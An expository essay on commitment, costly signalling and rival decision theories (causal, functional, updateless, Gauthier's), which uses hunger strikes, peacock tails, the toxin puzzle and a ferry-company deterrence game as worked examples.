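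The days a hunger striker has already endured give him no reason to continue, so he needs a new one each day. Biggs suggests that one reason was the shame a prisoner expected to feel if he surrendered, which could offset the hunger. This shame is a penalty for backing down, and fellow prisoners can increase it. Todd Andrews, who joined the Mountjoy strike of April 1920, later wrote that it was a mistake to think the strikers took part voluntarily, because the moral pressure on them was so great. A mass strike may therefore reveal more about the group's discipline than about each member's commitment, though the government has to deal with the group anyway.

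Authorities can interrupt a hunger strike as the harm to the prisoner mounts. Britain's 1913 "Cat and Mouse" Act let them release a starving prisoner and arrest her again once she had recovered. She still suffered, but she had to start her fast again after each arrest, which made a death in custody much less likely. Biggs also expects hunger strikes to make less sense when a government is executing prisoners. The movement already has martyrs, and a government that kills prisoners deliberately has shown that it can tolerate the death of one who won't eat.

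### Whom the suffering persuades

Suffering that protesters seek out often affects other people more than it affects the opponent. In *When Costs are Benefits*, Biggs (2014) examines protesters who sought out hardship in India under British rule and in the American civil rights movement. He judges that their suffering had only minor effects on the authorities and more influence on supporters and a wider public.

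Supporters need to know whether a leader is acting for personal gain. An opportunist would take part only if he expected to gain more than he lost, so a leader who accepts a loss greater than any private reward is evidently not one. In 1918 textile workers in Ahmedabad, who had gone weeks without pay, complained that Gandhi came and went by car and ate elegant food. The next day he announced that he would neither eat nor use a car until they won or died fighting. The employers agreed to a compromise within two days.

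The hardship that protesters accept can be evidence to the wider public of how bad their situation is. Black Americans said that segregated lunch counters humiliated them, white Southerners said that desegregation would oppress them, and a distant observer could not tell from the words alone who would suffer more. When people who had tried to buy lunch chose two months in jail over a fine, the observer learned something about how much ending segregation mattered to them.

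Biggs compares such protests with an ordinary strike over pay. The comparison suggests a good test of whether a cost is part of the message, which is whether the protesters would welcome someone else covering it. Strikers would gladly let a rich sympathiser make up their lost wages, because the pressure on the employer comes from his own losses. Martin Luther King, however, was furious when the mayor of Albany, Georgia, secretly arranged for someone to pay King's fine, cutting short the 45 days in jail he had chosen. King had damaged his standing the previous winter by posting bond two days into an earlier stay, and the mayor had now taken away his means of proving his commitment.

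By this test, Parfit's drug is not a costly signal, because the owner would welcome a version that did no harm. The prisoner who injures himself, however, would gain nothing from an injury that others knew was painless.

Observers can always refuse to take self-inflicted suffering as evidence of commitment. Biggs notes that opponents accuse hunger strikers of eating in secret, and dismiss people who die for a cause as deranged or as dupes of an organisation. He adds that protesters tend to conceal how deliberately they seek suffering, for fear of seeming manipulative. This is an odd constraint, because the signal's value depends on the suffering being voluntary.

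### Handicaps

Biologists have argued for decades about whether a signal has to hurt its sender. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's tail is believable because it is a burden that only a healthy bird could survive carrying, an idea he called the handicap principle. Many biologists doubted it until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in which males choose how much to advertise, females infer quality from the advertisement, and honest advertising is stable.

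A simple example shows how such a model works. Let a male's quality *q* lie between 1 and 2, let his benefit equal the quality *p* that females attribute to him, and let an ornament of size *a* cost him *a*/*q*, so that the same ornament is cheaper for a better male. If females read quality correctly from an ornament of size *a*(*q*), a male who pretends to have quality *p* gets

*p* − *a*(*p*)/*q*.

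For signals to be honest, this must be greatest when *p* = *q*, so *a*′(*q*) = *q*. If the worst male grows no ornament, then *a*(*q*) = (*q*² − 1)/2. The best male grows an ornament of size 1.5, which costs him 0.75 and leaves him with 1.25. The same ornament would cost the worst male 1.5 and leave him with 0.5, when he could have had 1 by growing none.

Dustin Penn and Szabolcs Számadó argued in 2020 that biologists were wrong to take Grafen's model as a vindication of Zahavi. The signal stays honest because a poor male would lose more by exaggerating than he would gain, even if a good male loses nothing by signalling. In the deterrence game, a display that took 7 from ordinary defenders and nothing from resolute ones would separate them perfectly and leave resolute defenders with their full 10, and it would still work if resolute defenders enjoyed it.

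This seems true of people as well as birds. A bird could reliably signal strength with a patch of dark feathers that takes almost no energy to grow, as long as its rivals attacked weak birds that wore one. Self-injury hurts honest signallers as well as liars, though perhaps not equally. An agent has no reason to hurt itself if it can find an act that is painful only to liars.

### Emotions that show

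Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that people's emotions act as such a device. Someone who would feel very guilty about cheating has a reason to keep a promise even when no one could punish him for breaking it, and someone who angers easily has a reason to resist an attack even when yielding would otherwise leave him better off. In the deterrence game, the resolute defender could be an ordinary one who gets so angry at yielding that it lowers his payoff by 4. Guilt can likewise lead the hitchhiker to keep his promise, if breaking it would trouble him more than losing $1,000.

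These feelings are contingent costs, but other people cannot inspect guilt as they can a bond filed with the harbour board. Frank argues that emotions show in the face, the voice and blushing, partly through muscles that people cannot easily control, so cheats find the signs hard to fake.

Frank expected some cheats to survive among honest people because checking who is honest takes effort. Suppose two people each get 2 from a joint venture if both are honest, a cheat leaves an honest partner with 0, and working alone brings 1. If a share *r* of people are honest, someone who trusts everybody gets an average of 2*r*. Someone who can identify cheats perfectly, with effort equivalent to a loss of 0.1, works alone instead of joining them and gets 2*r* + (1 − *r*) − 0.1. Scrutiny is therefore worthwhile only while more than one person in ten is a cheat. Below that level, people stop checking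 and cheating becomes advantageous again.

Parfit raises a simpler worry, that it may be best to appear trustworthy while never doing what one believes will be worse for oneself. Such a person gets into every profitable agreement and breaks the ones he can break safely. The worry disappears only if everyone is transparent, which Parfit points out has its own dangers. If everyone were transparent and never acted against their own interests, anyone who became disposed to fulfil every threat could enslave the rest by threatening mutual destruction. The others could protect themselves by becoming, just as transparently, people who ignore threats, much like Yudkowsky's rock.

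### How well others have to see

Most people's dispositions are partly visible to others. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier worked out how visible they have to be for a cooperative disposition to benefit the person who has it. In his model, conditional cooperators cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with anyone they recognise as another conditional cooperator and defect otherwise, while everyone else always defects.

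Let the payoffs be 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Let *r* be the share of conditional cooperators, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other, and *q* the chance that one of them mistakes a defector for a cooperator and is exploited. A conditional cooperator starts from 1, gains 1 from each mutual recognition and loses 1 each time it is exploited, so it averages

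1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*.

A defector also starts from 1 and gains 2 whenever it exploits someone, so it averages 1 + 2*rq*. The cooperative disposition does better if *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* > 2*rq*, and dividing by *rq* gives

*p*/*q* > 1/*r* + 1.

If half the population cooperates conditionally, mutual recognition has to be more than three times as likely as exploitation. Suppose everyone has the same probability of judging another person correctly, and their judgments are independent. Then the probability of mutual recognition, *p*, is the square of that probability, and the probability of exploitation, *q*, is the chance of an error. From these we can calculate how accurate people's judgments must be in each population.

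| Share of conditional cooperators | Ratio *p*/*q* must exceed | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 11 | 92 percent |
| 25 percent | 5 | 85 percent |
| 50 percent | 3 | 79 percent |
| 90 percent | 2.1 | 74 percent |

The calculation leaves out pairs of cooperators in which only one recognises the other. People who judged at random could never meet the condition, because the ratio has to be above 2 no matter how common cooperators are, and random judgment keeps the ratio at 1 or below.

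People fall far short of this when judging whether strangers are lying. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo reviewed the experiments in 2006 and found an average accuracy of 54 percent. Judges believed 61 percent of true statements and 53 percent of lies. If people recognised cooperators at those rates, *p* would be about 0.37 and *q* would be 0.53, a ratio of 0.7.

Spotting a lie in a short recording is harder than judging someone after a conversation, though, and tests closer to Gauthier's problem are more encouraging. Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had strangers talk for half an hour before playing a single prisoner's dilemma, and asked each to predict what the others would do. Players whose partners expected them to defect did so about twice as often as players overall. The predictions were therefore informative, but they don't establish a ratio of three to one. Some players may also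 have made promises during the conversation, so their partners may have been judging more than faces.

Gauthier's condition depends on the ratio of *p* to *q*, so people with poor judgment can still satisfy it by being cautious. A cooperator who trusts only the few people she is sure of will miss many good partners, which lowers *p*. But if she is hardly ever wrong about those few, *q* falls by a much larger proportion.

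### When nobody can see a disposition

Economists have asked what happens to such dispositions over many generations when people act on their preferences but their material payoffs determine how many descendants or imitators they have. Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in 2001 that when no one can observe anyone else's preferences, people who care only about their own material payoff prevail in a wide range of environments, provided that people interact in groups that are small compared with the population. This is because others can't respond to a preference they can't see, so an unusual preference changes only its owner's behaviour, usually in ways that lower his material payoff.

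Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya reached a similar result in 2007 for pairs of people who meet at random. Only efficient outcomes can be stable if people can observe each other's preferences. Otherwise, a stable outcome has to be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs, which in the prisoner's dilemma means that everyone defects. They also found that even a very small chance of observing preferences may destabilize an inefficient equilibrium that would otherwise be stable.

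The deterrence game works much the same way if the ordinary defender's payoffs are the material ones. Suppose no challenger can tell the types apart and most defenders are resolute, so nearly all challengers stay out. If one in a hundred enters anyway, ordinary defenders' average payoff is 0.03 higher than resolute defenders', so ordinary defenders slowly become the majority. Every challenger then enters, the payoff gap widens to 3, and the resolute type dies out.

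This decline doesn't happen if slightly more than one challenger in 200 can recognise an ordinary defender and enter against it. Resolute defenders then do better than ordinary ones and remain the majority. When resolute defenders are rare, they have much more trouble becoming established. Challengers that can't see a defender's type assume that it will yield, so a resolute defender gets 10 when a challenger recognises it and 1 otherwise. An ordinary defender gets 4, so a resolute one does better only if more than a third of challengers can recognise it.

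## Whether it is rational to follow through

Suppose the ferry company has repainted its fleet at a cost of 2 and announced that it will fight any entrant, and a rival has launched a boat anyway. No bond or contract forces the company to fight, and no later rival is watching. The company is an ordinary defender, so fighting would now leave it 3 worse off than yielding. Even given these facts, philosophers disagree about whether the company's earlier plan could give it a reason to fight.

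### Committing beforehand, yielding afterwards

A causal decision theorist considers only what each act would cause. The company can no longer change the fact that it paid for the paint or that the rival launched. Fighting would cause a worse result than yielding, so the theorist concludes that the company should yield. Before the launch, the same theorist might have told the company to pay for a bond, because seeing the bond would have caused the rival to stay away.

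*Functional Decision Theory* describes two commitments offered to an agent who follows causal decision theory. The first is a device that will make her leave the visible $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. She accepts because it takes effect before the predictor decides whether to fill the closed box, so it makes the $1,000,000 more likely to be there. The second would bind her to give up smoking in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. She refuses because giving up would not protect her from cancer. By the same reasoning, she could have grounds to file a public bond, which can change how others act, but not to make a private vow that they will never learn about.

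This advice changes with time. Yesterday, the company should have paid up to 6 for a bond that was sure to deter the rival. If it had bought one and the rival had entered anyway, it should pay up to 3 today to get rid of it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a theory cannot be the right standard of rationality if, by that standard, people should stop following it in future problems. Some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept the inconsistency and consider it rational.

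### An intention that pays

A company with no bond might try just intending to fight. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) shows why this is harder than it sounds. A billionaire offers someone $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If she has the intention at midnight, she will be paid hours before she is due to drink, and she doesn't have to drink to keep the money.

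She knows at midnight that by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and that drinking will only make her ill. If she expects to act rationally and thinks drinking would be irrational, she expects not to drink, so she cannot sincerely intend to. The $1,000,000 gives her a reason to want the intention but no reason to drink. Offering her money to believe that the earth is flat would fail in the same way.

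The company faces the same problem in a fare war. If intending to fight could deter the rival, the company would gain 6 because the rival believed it, not because it fought.

The puzzle also depends on someone being able to detect the intention. Kavka assumes a perfect test, as Wapner (2024) points out, whereas current estimates put the accuracy of machine lie detection at 70 to 80 percent. Suppose the illness is as bad as losing $10,000. With a test that is right 75 percent of the time, someone who intends to drink and does so averages $740,000, and someone who doesn't intend to averages $250,000. With a test no better than chance, the averages are $490,000 and $500,000. An unreadable person therefore has no reason even to want to have the intention, and the unreadable ferry company is in the same position.

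### Better off than without the plan

Edward McClennen defended what he called resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A "sophisticated" chooser predicts what she will want later and adopts only plans that she will then want to carry out. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out because she adopted it, even if she would otherwise prefer to do something else. McClennen argued on practical grounds that resolute choosers do better, because sophisticated choosers have to give up good plans or spend resources binding themselves.

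From the start, the unreadable company's plan to pay and then yield was better than a plan to pay and then fight. A resolute company would have adopted the first plan and would now yield, so resolution doesn't require it to fight.

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) offers a test of which plans it is rational to follow through on. In its example, two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart, and both would do better by harvesting together. The farmer whose crop ripens first is about to retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by returning his neighbour's help. He is a poor liar, and his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. If he considers only future consequences, his neighbour will foresee that he won't return the help, and both will harvest alone.

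Gauthier assumes that a person's reasons come from the aim of having their life go as well as possible. A way of deliberating serves this aim through both the acts it selects and the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. Gauthier concludes that the rational way of deliberating is the one that makes a person's life go best when both effects count. An act is rational if that way of deliberating supports it, even if another act would be better from that moment on. The retiring farmer can therefore sincerely promise his help, and should give it.

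Gauthier adds the condition that a person should carry out a commitment only if doing so leaves him better off than if he had not made it. The farmer's promise meets this condition, and so does the hitchhiker's, because he pays $1,000 for a rescue worth $1,000,000 to him. Gauthier also thinks that the person in Kavka's puzzle should drink the toxin. To those who find this mad, he replies that they would surely agree to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube timed to deliver the toxin, if nothing else would convince the billionaire. Deciding to drink it earns the same money without the uncomfortable night.

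An opponent of Gauthier can accept that it would be worth making oneself intend to drink the toxin and still deny that drinking it is rational. Gauthier admits that this position is consistent, but he objects that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating when another available account of rationality does not. This is a fair reason to prefer his account, but it doesn't prove that the account is correct.

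Threats generally fail his test because they fall due when they have not worked, whereas promises fall due when they have. In another of his stories, two neighbours maintain a lane together until one stops contributing, and the other threatens to let the lane decay. If the threat doesn't work, carrying it out leaves the threatener with no usable lane, when he could have maintained it alone. The ferry company's threat also fails the test. Fighting gives the company 1, or −1 after paying for the paint, whereas without the threat it would have yielded and got 4. By Gauthier's test, it should therefore yield. A rational company would know this in advance, so it could not have made the threat sincerely.

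Gauthier had earlier held that if a threat was worth making, it was rational to carry it out. On this view, leaving the paint aside, a company that had expected to deter more than one rival in three would have to fight a rival that entered anyway. He gave up this view because when a threat fails, the company learns that it was wrong to think making the threat was its best course.

The same condition rules out some useful promises. Suppose that exchanging help has an 80 percent chance of being worth 8 to the first farmer and is otherwise worth 0, while harvesting alone is worth 5. Exchanging help is worth more to him on average, at 6.4. But he will return the help only if the exchange turns out to be worth 8 to him, so his neighbour can expect an average of 8 from helping him. The neighbour would get 9 by harvesting alone, and therefore refuses to help.

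Gauthier deals with such cases by applying the test to whole policies of promising or threatening. Suppose the ferry company has twenty routes and nineteen rivals have stayed away because they could tell it would fight. The twentieth enters. Fighting brings the company's total to 191, compared with 80 if it had never had the policy, so Gauthier's test now supports fighting. A causal theorist would tell the company to yield, for a total of 194. If fighting on the last route brought −200, however, the total would be −10 and the policy would fail the test. Gauthier calls such threats "apocalyptic" and argues that a rational agent cannot sincerely make one, however unlikely it is to fail as a deterrent.

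Gauthier limits his argument to situations in which sincerity works better than deception, which it doesn't for an agent others cannot read. If the nineteen rivals could not read the company, they would also have stayed away from one that secretly planned to yield to the twentieth. Fighting the twentieth would then leave the company 3 worse off than bluffing. An unreadable hitchhiker could likewise have got his lift by falsely promising to pay, so Gauthier's argument gives him no reason to pay. The hitchhiker may have a moral reason, but Gauthier sets morality aside.

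### When others respond to the procedure

Functional and updateless theorists hold that following through can be rational even if it doesn't leave the agent better off in the case at hand. *Functional Decision Theory* describes a blackmailer with information that would cost her and her target $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has a program that will publish it unless the target sends her $1,000 within a day, and she will run it only if she predicts that the target will pay. Causal and evidential agents pay the demand, since $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. A functional agent refuses, because a blackmailer who predicts well rarely blackmails people whose decision procedure leads them to refuse. If she wrongly expects payment from nine in 10,000 such people, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. If she is wrong about more than one in 1,000, the functional agent pays.

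A functional defender treats an entrant in the same way. Against a challenger that predicts with 90 percent accuracy, a policy of fighting averages 9.1 and a policy of yielding averages 4.6, so it fights the occasional entrant and gets 1 instead of 4. An updateless defender does the same. Both would also carry out threats that Gauthier rules out. For example, if a fight would leave the defender with −200 but the challenger predicts with 99 percent accuracy, a policy of fighting averages 7.9 and a policy of yielding averages 4.06.

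If a rival cannot predict what the company will do, functional and updateless decision theorists agree with causal ones that the company should yield. But when later rivals are watching, even causal theorists recommend fighting if that would probably deter one of them.

| The company's situation after entry | Causal theory | Gauthier's test | Functional and updateless theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival could not read it, and nobody is watching | Yield | Yield | Yield |
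| The rival could not read it, but a fight would probably deter a later one | Fight | Fight | Fight |
| A single rival predicted it with 90 percent accuracy | Yield | Yield | Fight |
| The last of twenty such rivals has entered, and the policy of fighting has paid so far | Yield | Fight | Fight |

### Judging a choice by how its makers fare

The main argument for following through in the last two cases is that agents who do so get more of what they want. Schwarz disputes this in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines a man who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and is certain he will never face such a situation again. A functional decision theorist tells him to refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz finds this advice insane because the man is already being blackmailed, and nothing he chooses now can undo that.

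Schwarz admits he cannot prove this to someone with the opposite intuition, so he turns to the claim that functional agents do better. Whether they do depends on which agents one compares. Among defenders facing an entrant, those that yield get 4 and those that fight get 1. Among all defenders whose challengers predict with 90 percent accuracy, those with a policy of fighting do better on average, because they rarely face an entrant. Schwarz thinks the second comparison would be sensible for an engineer designing an agent, but he would rather judge a decision theory by comparing results across many kinds of problem, regardless of how the agents came to face them.

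Yudkowsky and Soares reply that functional agents do at least as well as others in every "fair" problem they know of. A problem is fair in this sense if the outcome depends on what an agent does or would do, and not on how it decides. They concede that they have no precise definition of fairness. Schwarz objects that they need a notion of fairness tailored to their own theory.

An unreadable defender doesn't have to settle this, because yielding does better on both comparisons.

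Schwarz suggests that one could also make an agent resist blackmail by changing what it cares about. A man proud enough to prefer ruin to paying would refuse even if he weighed only what his choice would cause. In the deterrence game, such a change would turn an ordinary defender into a resolute one. But it doesn't help an ordinary defender decide what to do, because the defender's payoffs already include whatever pride it has.

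### Agents that reason alike

A rival that cannot tell what the company intends to do may still know how similar companies behave. Suppose it has gone through thirty years of a trade journal and found that ferry companies nearly always yield. The company belongs to that group, so its choice might seem to have some bearing on what the rival found.

The choice may be only evidence. By fighting, the company learns that companies like it are perhaps fiercer than it had thought. This is useless once the rival has entered, since learning it won't make the rival leave. For the same reason, evidential agents in *Functional Decision Theory* refuse to pay the driver once they are safely in the city.

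Acting to produce good news can also be expensive. In another example from the same paper, a homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000. He explains that he sent it only because either the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. An evidential agent pays, because paying would mean that the house has no termites. Causal and functional agents don't pay, because their choice doesn't affect whether the house has termites.

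Functional theorists hold that a choice can sometimes settle what similar agents do, and not just provide evidence about it. Whether it does depends on why the agents are alike. Two working calculators that add 6,288 and 1,048 must give the same answer, even on opposite sides of the world, because they perform the same calculation. They may also both be pink, but painting one green would not change the colour of the other. If ferry companies yield because their owners tend to be timid, the similarity is like the shared colour, or like the lesion that causes both smoking and cancer. If they all follow one pricing manual, it is more like the shared sum. Had the manual recommended fighting, the journal would have contained many reports of fare wars, and the rival would not have entered the market.

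Yudkowsky and Soares describe an election in which each of ten people can spend $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten do. If they all know that they are causal agents, each votes only if she already expects the other nine to. Functional agents who know that they reason alike all vote, because each treats her conclusion as the conclusion of all ten.

The company may not know which kind of similarity it has. Let *c* be the chance that rivals know the result of its calculation and that enough ordinary companies decide by the same calculation to make fights more likely than not. If the result is to fight, the company gets 10 if both conditions hold and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 9*c*. If the result is to yield, it gets 4 either way. An updateless company should therefore fight if *c* was more than one third before it learned of the entry. A company that updates would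 treat the entry as a sign that its choice doesn't influence whether rivals enter, and would yield.

A chance of one third is probably too high for most real companies. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that agents who share a decision theory may still use different decision procedures, because they may describe the problem differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts. He adds that an agent may have a reason to break the link between its decisions and its counterpart's, if it can. A ferry company that quietly yielded while the others fought would still benefit from their reputation for fighting. A functional theorist would answer that if the companies reason alike, they will all think of this and yield, and none will have a reputation to benefit from. That answer is right about companies that follow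 the same manual exactly, but a rival with a copy of the manual could predict what they will do.

Schwarz describes a case in which this kind of reasoning gives a very strange result. A man is deciding whether to have children, knowing that they would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under the theory, he should have children. A reader replied that the story is contradictory if father and son are certain to choose alike, but Schwarz had meant only that they probably would. The recommendation is hard to defend because the man already exists, whatever he chooses.

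### Promising to act as one would have promised

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* starts from the point, which everyone accepts, that people sometimes do better if they bind themselves in advance. A person could therefore make a "great commitment", resolving now, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed herself to. She would then pay the driver and refuse the blackmailer, as a functional agent would, but she wouldn't have to believe that these acts are rational when the time comes. The post uses "commitment theory" for the study of how people should make their future selves act irrationally, and leaves the question of which choices are rational to decision theory. Its author prefers the usual functional view, but offers this one as a compromise that others may find easier to accept.

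The post tests the idea on an example adapted from the philosopher Will MacAskill. The last person in the universe must take one of two boxes. Taking the right-hand box will cover her home in glitter that takes hours to clean up. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion times, put a bomb in the left-hand box if he expected her to take the right-hand one, and otherwise left it empty. She can see a bomb in the left-hand box. A policy of taking the left-hand box avoids the glitter at almost no risk, so someone who had thought the risk worth taking and made the great commitment would now take the box with the bomb and burn to death.

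The post compares keeping the great commitment with keeping an evening resolution to get up early, and leaves open whether anyone could keep the commitment with her life at stake. The difficulty is much like Kavka's. A person who believes that the promised act will be irrational has to rely on loyalty to her past self to go through with it. That loyalty is enough to get people out of bed, but it might not be enough when they face a bomb.

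The great commitment doesn't require a company to fight when others cannot predict what it will do. A secret commitment to fight would have deterred no one, and the company never made a public one, though doing so might have been worthwhile.

DiGiovanni uses a similar distinction to deny that functional agents have any general advantage. A causal agent can commit itself whenever doing so will cause others to expect something useful. In his view, agents prosper when observers respond in ways that help them, not when they do things that would have helped if someone had been able to observe them. One reader objected that causal agents who make all these commitments have in effect become functional agents. DiGiovanni answered that the two still differ when a commitment could not have influenced anyone, and that the functional agent then makes a sacrifice for no benefit.

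They also disagreed about the counterfactual mugging, Dai's puzzle about whether to hand a predictor $100 once the coin has landed heads. DiGiovanni had in mind a causal agent that had no chance to commit itself before meeting the predictor, and that agent keeps its $100. The reader thought any sensible causal agent would have committed itself in advance to paying in such situations. Both may be right, since they are describing agents with different histories.

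All sides can accept that a policy of fighting entrants does better on average against rivals that predict well, and that a company does worse by fighting once a rival has entered. They disagree about whether a choice's rationality depends on what it achieves from then on or on how well the policy or way of deliberating behind it does as a whole. Further facts about the payoffs would not settle this. Schwarz and the functional theorists both concede that the other side's intuitions are hard to dislodge.

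The question about similar agents is partly factual, because one could find out whether ferry companies use the same manual. But even someone who knew exactly how every company made its decisions would need a rule for which other decisions to treat as varying with a given company's own. Causal theorists have well-developed methods for inferring causes from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no comparable methods for inferring the wider kind of dependence that their theory needs. They call finding them perhaps the largest open problem in the study of their theory.
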